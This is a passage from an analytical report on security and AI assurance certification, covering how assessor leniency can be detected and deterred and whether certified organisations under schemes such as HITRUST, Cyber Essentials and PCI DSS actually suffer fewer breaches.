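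Random assignment prevents companies from choosing a lenient assessor, but it might send an assessor who knows banks to examine a hospital's dosing calculator. A scheme can avoid this by drawing at random from the assessors qualified for each sector, if it has enough of them. A small scheme with two assessors who understand medical AI can only alternate between them, so the companies they assess will soon be able to predict which one they will get.

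### Repeat checks

A scheme can find lenient assessors directly by sending a second assessor to a random selection of companies. In Gujarat, the engineers repeated readings a median of ten days after the first visit. An AI scheme would need to freeze a copy of the system and its evidence, in case the provider replaced the model before the repeat check.

The scheme also has to allow for honest disagreement. Gujarat's pay formula averaged an auditor's results over nine pollutants, so one odd reading mattered less. An AI scheme could compare averages across HITRUST's 44 AI requirements. An honest assessor will score some requirements higher than the repeat check and others lower, while a lenient one will score consistently higher.

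Repeat checks are less useful in small schemes. Suppose that a bad assessor wrongly passes 29% of companies, the rate of false reports in Gujarat, and that a repeat check always exposes a wrong pass.

| | Small scheme | Large scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments a year | 50 | 5,000 |
| Assessor firms | 5 | 50 |
| Repeat checks a year, at 20% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Repeat checks per firm | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of catching the bad assessor within a year | 50% | More than 99% |

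The large scheme could halve its repeat checks and still have a 97% chance of catching the bad assessor. If each check costs £10,000, it would then pay £1,000 per certificate, while the small scheme pays £2,000 for much weaker protection. A small scheme should therefore use some of its repeat checks on suspicious assessments, such as those that finished unusually quickly or produced reports that closely resemble another client's.

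Whoever does the repeat check should know about the first assessor's interests. RAND did this when it published the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells security tests. It gave the independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether the methods or recommendations favoured that company.

### Accreditation and a new profession

Under accreditation, another organisation checks the assessor. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for British certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers pay for their own accreditation, which creates a similar conflict of interest, but in a country with only one accreditation body they can't switch to a more lenient one. The cost is largely fixed, so it adds more to each certificate in a small scheme. If accreditation cost a scheme's certifiers £50,000 a year in total, it would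 add £10 to each certificate in the large scheme above and £1,000 in the small one.

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology department, DSIT, counted 524 companies that offer AI assurance, meaning checks on whether AI systems are trustworthy. Independent assessors were a fairly small part of this market. The law firm Burges Salmon lists three options the government considered: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. The government chose to start with individuals and treated the other two as longer-term goals. This order makes sense because, as ICAEW notes, technical standards are still few and limited in scope, so there is little to judge a process against.

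A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, began the work in June 2026. In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, lists a third task, mapping the information assessors need from their clients. The group calls these the building blocks of a future certification for professionals, and describes AI auditing as the most mature role. BCS says the consortium will also explore whether certification or registration suits the profession better.

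Better skills would help assessors who can't recognise a weak prompt filter, but would do much less to stop those who recognise one and pass it anyway. *Going pro?* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, says that professions usually develop through training or certification, and sometimes through codes of conduct and membership bodies. SOC 2 auditors already have all of these, yet some still sign copied reports. A code of conduct is more effective if someone can expel members who break it, but if the code is voluntary, an expelled member can still find work elsewhere.

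Professional exams also cost a small scheme's assessors more per assessment. An assessor who spends £5,000 on qualifying needs £100 from each company to recover it if they assess 50 companies before the qualification has to be renewed, but £1,000 from each if they assess only five.

### Making assessors pay for mistakes

Edelman suggests that certifiers should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certificates, even though that was their purpose. Courts have sometimes held certifiers responsible. In 2021 a French appeal court found the German certifier TÜV Rheinland negligent in its work for PIP, a company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it.

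Full liability could drive out small assessors. Suppose one assessment in 100 leads to a successful claim of £500,000. The expected cost is £5,000 per assessment, which would raise a £10,000 fee by half before the assessor's insurer adds its costs and profit. Large audit firms could absorb one such claim, but a firm of six people could not. Assessors might also protect themselves by testing only what the scheme prescribes and writing vaguer reports.

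A scheme could hold assessors liable only for skipping a required test or inventing a result, and cap that liability at ten times the fee. The letter company's assessor would then risk £100,000 to protect £40,000 in future fees if it signed for a test that never took place. It would not be liable for failing to think of scanned letters.

Several small schemes could also share these costs. If five of them used the same pool of assessors and the same team for repeat checks, the team would have more of each assessor's work to sample, and an assessor expelled from one scheme for inventing results couldn't move to another of the five.

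## Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

Even with honest assessors, certification is little use to the hospital if certified suppliers are breached as often as others. Most published figures show certified organisations doing better, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. But many of these figures come from bodies that run or promote the schemes, and none shows how much of the difference certification caused.

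### HITRUST's breach rate

HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report* (2026) states that 0.38% of certified environments reported a breach in 2025, down from 0.59% in 2024 and 0.64% in both 2022 and 2023. An environment is the set of systems that a certificate covers, and HITRUST counts only breaches inside it. Companies' contracts require them to report these breaches. Assessors also ask about them at the one-year check on an r2 certification, and HITRUST searches public sources for breaches that companies did not report.

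HITRUST also says only 0.56% of certified environments reported a breach over four years. That figure matches the average of the four yearly rates, so a company that stayed certified for all four years would have had about a 2.2% risk of reporting a breach in that time.

For comparison, HITRUST cites surveys by the UK government, KPMG, Talker Research and the insurer Munich Re.

| Who answered | What counted | Share |
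|---|---|---|
| HITRUST, on certified environments | A reported breach inside the environment in 2025 | 0.38% |
| UK businesses (UK government, 2025) | Any breach or attack in the past 12 months | 43% |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion (KPMG, 2024) | A recent attack that led to a breach | 40% |
| US executives and security managers (Talker Research, 2025) | The company has experienced a data breach | 43% |
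| Companies that Munich Re interviewed (2024) | The company has been affected by a breach | 47% |

HITRUST takes this gap as a sign that its kind of certification makes breaches much less likely. But the British figure includes phishing emails that fooled nobody, and the surveys cover whole companies. If thieves took patients' details from the letter company's email while only its drafting tool was certified, the theft would count towards the British figure but not HITRUST's.

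The breach rate can change tenfold depending on what counts as a breach. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed an official survey of Israeli firms. Of these firms, 46% had to handle an attack in the past year, but only about a tenth of those, or under 5% of the total, said that they had suffered harm.

Certified companies also have a reason not to disclose a breach, since they can lose their certificate over it. Others may not yet know they have been breached. HITRUST cites an IBM figure of 279 days for healthcare organisations to identify a breach, and a one-year certificate may expire in that time.

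HITRUST also checked the 50 largest of the 710 breaches in the US government's 2025 list of healthcare breaches and found none in a certified environment. If certification had no effect and certified environments made up 1% of the places where a large breach could happen, there would still be a 61% chance of finding none among the 50.

### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

The British government has more impressive evidence for Cyber Essentials, its scheme of five basic control themes. In her 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister Feryal Clark said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones, and that the government could now prove the scheme worked. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites an earlier figure of 80%, from a comparison of 2022 claims among organisations with the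 same insurance policy.

This is better evidence than HITRUST's because the insurer records claims from both groups in the same way. But a claim isn't the same as a breach. IASME runs the scheme for the government, and its *Cyber Liability Insurance* explains that British organisations with a turnover under £20 million get up to £25,000 of cover when they certify the whole organisation. A firm that got its policy with a certificate may forget it has one, while a firm that bought cover separately will probably remember to claim. If the 92% figure includes these bundled policies, part of the difference may be because certified firms are less likely to claim after a breach.

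Insurers also choose their customers, which could bias the result the other way. If an insurer turns away uncertified firms with poor security, the uncertified firms left in its records are more secure than the average uncertified firm, and certification will look less useful than it is.

A difference of 92% is hard to explain by carefulness alone. Careless firms would have to be at least 12.5 times as common among the uncertified, and carelessness would have to make a claim at least 12.5 times as likely. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this kind of argument in 1959 to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. But several smaller differences could together explain the gap, because their effects multiply. If uncertified firms had four times the risk for other reasons, and were three times as likely to claim after an incident, certified firms would make about 92% fewer claims even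 if certification prevented no attacks. The scheme probably does prevent some attacks, but the claims data don't show how many.

The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasted the minister's figure with record levels of cyberattacks in Britain. Those attacks aren't evidence against the scheme either, because fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate. Even perfect protection for those that did would barely change the national total.

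### What the government's evaluation measured

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that had or used to have Cyber Essentials and 516 that had never had it. It asked about opinions and habits. It did not try to measure successful attacks, because these may be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them.

Of the certified or formerly certified organisations, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security, and Pye Tait Consulting thinks they were probably overconfident. Only 8% of the scheme's users had noticed fewer incidents since they began using it to manage their suppliers' risks, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

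The two groups may also have differed from the start. Certification bodies passed the survey link to their own customers, and those who replied may have been more satisfied. Users were more worried about attacks, scoring 5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7 for the other group. Pye Tait Consulting suggests that certification made them more aware of the risks, but organisations that were already worried may be more likely to seek certification.

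### Half the breaches, with no effect

Suppose there are 2,000 careful firms and 2,000 careless ones. Each year 2% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless firms suffer a breach, and certification changes neither figure. Because the careful firms already do most of the work that certification requires, three-quarters of them get certified, compared with only a quarter of the careless firms.

| | Careful firms | Breaches among them | Careless firms | Breaches among them | Overall breach rate |
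|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 1,500 | 30 | 500 | 50 | 80 in 2,000 (4%) |
| Not certified | 500 | 10 | 1,500 | 150 | 160 in 2,000 (8%) |

Certified firms have half the breach rate of uncertified firms, although certification made none of them safer. If each certificate covered half of a firm's systems, and the scheme owner counted only breaches in those systems, the reported rate for certified firms would fall from 4% to 2%, a quarter of the uncertified rate.

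The hospital should still prefer a certified supplier in this example, because certified firms have a breach rate of 4% rather than 8%. A certificate is useful to a buyer even if it only separates careful firms from careless ones. But if a government required all 4,000 firms to certify, there would still be 240 breaches, and the hospital could no longer use the certificate to identify careful firms.

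In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% of users of the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Their certificates are weaker evidence of how careful they were beforehand than certificates obtained voluntarily.

Selection can also make a good scheme look bad. Firms often improve their security after an attack, and those with the most worth stealing may be the keenest to certify. Similarly, dubious websites were apparently the keenest to get TRUSTe's privacy seal.

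### Payment cards

Companies that take card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and assessors check the larger ones every year. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reports that the company investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016, and that none of the breached companies was fully compliant at the time. Verizon also assesses compliance, and 55.4% of the companies it assessed in 2016 were fully compliant at an interim check, up from 11.1% in 2012.

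Chance can't explain this. If compliance made no difference, about 33 of 300 breaches should have hit compliant companies, even if only 11% of companies had been compliant throughout. But an investigator after a breach may find a fault that an ordinary assessor would miss, because the investigator knows that something failed and can spend weeks looking for it, while the assessor spends a week or two. The attackers may also have made the company non-compliant themselves, for instance by switching off its logs.

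A company can also be certified but no longer compliant when it is breached. Target's chief executive said the retailer was certified as meeting the standard in September 2013, about two months before criminals stole its customers' card numbers. A study like Verizon's can count such a company as non-compliant, but a customer who relied on the certificate would still have lost their card details.

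Comparing single requirements is slightly more informative. About 20% of the breached companies met the requirement on protecting stored card data, compared with 77% of the companies Verizon assessed in 2016. The periods differ, and breach investigators probably looked harder than assessors did, but the gap is large.

An earlier comparison found a smaller difference. IAPP's *PCI DSS security compliance often unmet* (2010) summarises a Verizon study of 200 assessments, in which breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant than the average organisation. Only 22% complied at their first assessment. If 22% is the right baseline, 11% of the breached organisations were compliant. If 100 out of 1,000 organisations were breached, the breach rate would then be 5% for compliant organisations and 11% for the rest.

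Compliance also lapses quickly. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports that the share of organisations Verizon found fully compliant fell to 27.9% in 2019. At most 47.6% could have been fully compliant in 2023, because Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) found that only that share fully met the requirement to test their security regularly. A study that compares companies by last year's certificate will therefore include many whose controls have since stopped working, which makes the standard look less effective than it would be if companies kept to it.

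### ISO/IEC 27001

Research on the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 has mostly examined its financial effects. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) summarises the main studies. Two of them, one covering 32 American companies and the other 25 American and European companies, found no significant benefit to share prices. A third, covering 111 certification announcements, found that share prices rose. A fourth linked certification to higher profits and productivity at 143 companies listed in the US.

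None of these results is a breach rate. A company's share price can rise because investors expect the certificate to win contracts, even if they think it does nothing for security. The certificate may also cover only one of the company's offices.

Claims about breaches themselves are weaker. PECB, which sells certification, states its main claim in the title of *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*. By its own count, fewer than 24,000 companies worldwide were certified in 2014, so a short list of large breaches could easily have included none of them.

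Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard of NTNU, a Norwegian university, studied technical security, which is closer to what the hospital wants to know. Toftegaard found that certification had a positive effect on small electricity grid operators, an unclear effect on medium-sized ones and apparently a negative effect on large ones. Perhaps small operators had the most basic work left to do. The British evaluation suggests that certified firms can still have gaps. Of 53 organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the controls in the five themes.

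### Do the controls work?

Certification can reduce breaches only if it leads firms to add controls and those controls stop attacks. Gandal and colleagues studied whether controls stop attacks. In their raw data, firms with more controls had more incidents, probably because many had added the controls after an attack or were attractive targets.

To get round this, they used a security guide that the Israeli government had published in June 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. Of 993 firms that knew about the guide, 384 said they had fully implemented it. Those firms had 15.8 of the survey's 20 controls on average, and 42% of them had to handle an attack in the past year. The other 609 had 14.7 controls on average, and 49% had to handle one. If the guide affected attacks only by leading firms to add controls, 1.1 extra controls reduced the share of firms handling an attack by 7 percentage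 points, or about 6 points per control.

The researchers' full model also accounts for firm size, industry and internet use. For the riskiest firms, it estimates that having all six basic controls, such as two-factor login and prompt updates, reduces the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

The "only" in that assumption is doubtful, because a firm that works through a guide of more than 140 pages probably also has more attentive staff, which a list of 20 yes-or-no questions would miss. The model's estimate of the controls' effect would then include some of what the staff achieved. "Incidents" also include failed attacks that a firm's security team had to deal with. Even so, this is probably the best evidence here that ordinary controls prevent attacks.

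There is less evidence for the first step. Most organisations in Pye Tait Consulting's survey thought they would have put the five themes' controls in place without the certificate. If they are right, certification added little to their security. But some of them said in interviews that getting certified had revealed gaps they hadn't known about, so they may be overestimating what they would have done alone.

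### Too early for AI certificates

HITRUST's report gives no separate breach rate for its AI certification. TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 Report Highlights Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) repeats HITRUST's statement that the certification covers over 97% of the AI attack techniques seen in early 2026. That figure measures how many of the techniques the requirements address, not whether certified companies withstood them.

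A breach rate for AI-certified organisations would mean little yet, because the AI security schemes date from late 2024 onwards and have few certificate holders. Suppose 100 companies had an AI certificate and their true breach rate was 0.56% a year, HITRUST's general average. The chance that none of them had a breach in a given year would be 57%, so a year without breaches would not show that the AI requirements helped.

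Incident records are also poor. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the US has no standard, mandatory system for reporting AI failures, and that the voluntary AI Incident Database lacks the authority and coverage to replace one. If a hidden instruction makes the letter tool leave out an allergy, data breach laws may not require anyone to report the failure, because no data has leaked.

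For leaks, researchers could compare lists of certified companies with public breach notices, which scheme owners don't control. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counted 1,969 separate breaches in notices from 20 state agencies and the federal health department in the first half of 2026. But ITRC's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) found that only 24% of breach notices in that period explained how the attack happened, so for most breaches researchers couldn't tell whether AI was involved. They should also count breaches rather than victims, since one attack on a learning platform accounted for nearly 80% of the 343 million people affected.

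### Studies that could answer the question

A large buyer could introduce a certification requirement in stages and choose at random which suppliers go first. If half of a health service's suppliers had to certify by 2028 and the rest by 2030, comparing the two groups' breaches between those dates would show the effect of the requirement. The Pentagon planned to phase in CMMC audits over several years, and could have estimated their effect by choosing some of the early contracts at random. The main difficulty is that suppliers in the second group may start preparing early.

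Researchers could also compare companies just above and just below a pass mark. If the mark is 83, a company that scores 84 is probably much like one that scores 82, but only the first gets the certificate. The method wouldn't work well for HITRUST's e1 and i1, where the pass mark is 83 but average scores in 2025 were above 98, so few companies are close to the mark. Companies near the mark may also fix a few problems until they pass. And because companies on both sides of the mark did nearly the same security work, the comparison would measure only what the certificate itself adds, not the value of preparing for it.

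A government could measure both by offering free certification to randomly chosen firms, then comparing all the firms that got an offer with all those that didn't, whether or not they certified. Comparing only the firms that accepted would bring back the selection problem.

The table gives estimates of how many firms such a study would need. They assume that certification halves the breach rate and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The estimates in the last column also assume that 40% of firms with an offer and 10% of firms without one get certified.

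| Yearly breach rate without certification | Firms needed if everyone with an offer certifies and nobody else does | Firms needed with realistic take-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 1,800 | 23,000 |
| 1% | 9,300 | 121,000 |

With realistic take-up, the study would need to be about 13 times larger, because the share of certified firms would differ by only 30 percentage points between the two groups. At a 5% breach rate, researchers would be trying to detect a difference between 4.75% and 4%.

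Cyber Essentials could recruit 23,000 firms, which no AI scheme could do today. It certified more than 31,000 organisations in the year to February 2024. With about 11,700 offers and a fee of £440, the certificates would cost the government roughly £2 million.

Finding out which firms had suffered a breach might be harder. Pye Tait Consulting's callers contacted 8,845 organisations to get 491 responses. At that rate, researchers would have to contact over 400,000 firms. Israel's survey was compulsory, and 81% of firms replied.

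Blind attack tests need far fewer systems than studies of real breaches because testers succeed much more often than real attackers. If testers with a week for each system could break into 60% of uncertified AI tools and 40% of certified ones, testing about 95 of each would be enough to detect the difference. At £10,000 per test, this would cost £1.9 million. The testers must not know which tools are certified, and they should all have the same time and information.

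This would tell the hospital whether to prefer a certified tool, and within months instead of years. It wouldn't show that certification made the tools safer, since careful companies might still be the ones that certify. The companies would have to agree to the tests, and those with the weakest tools would be the most likely to refuse. A group of hospitals could avoid this by writing consent into its contracts and choosing at random which suppliers to test.
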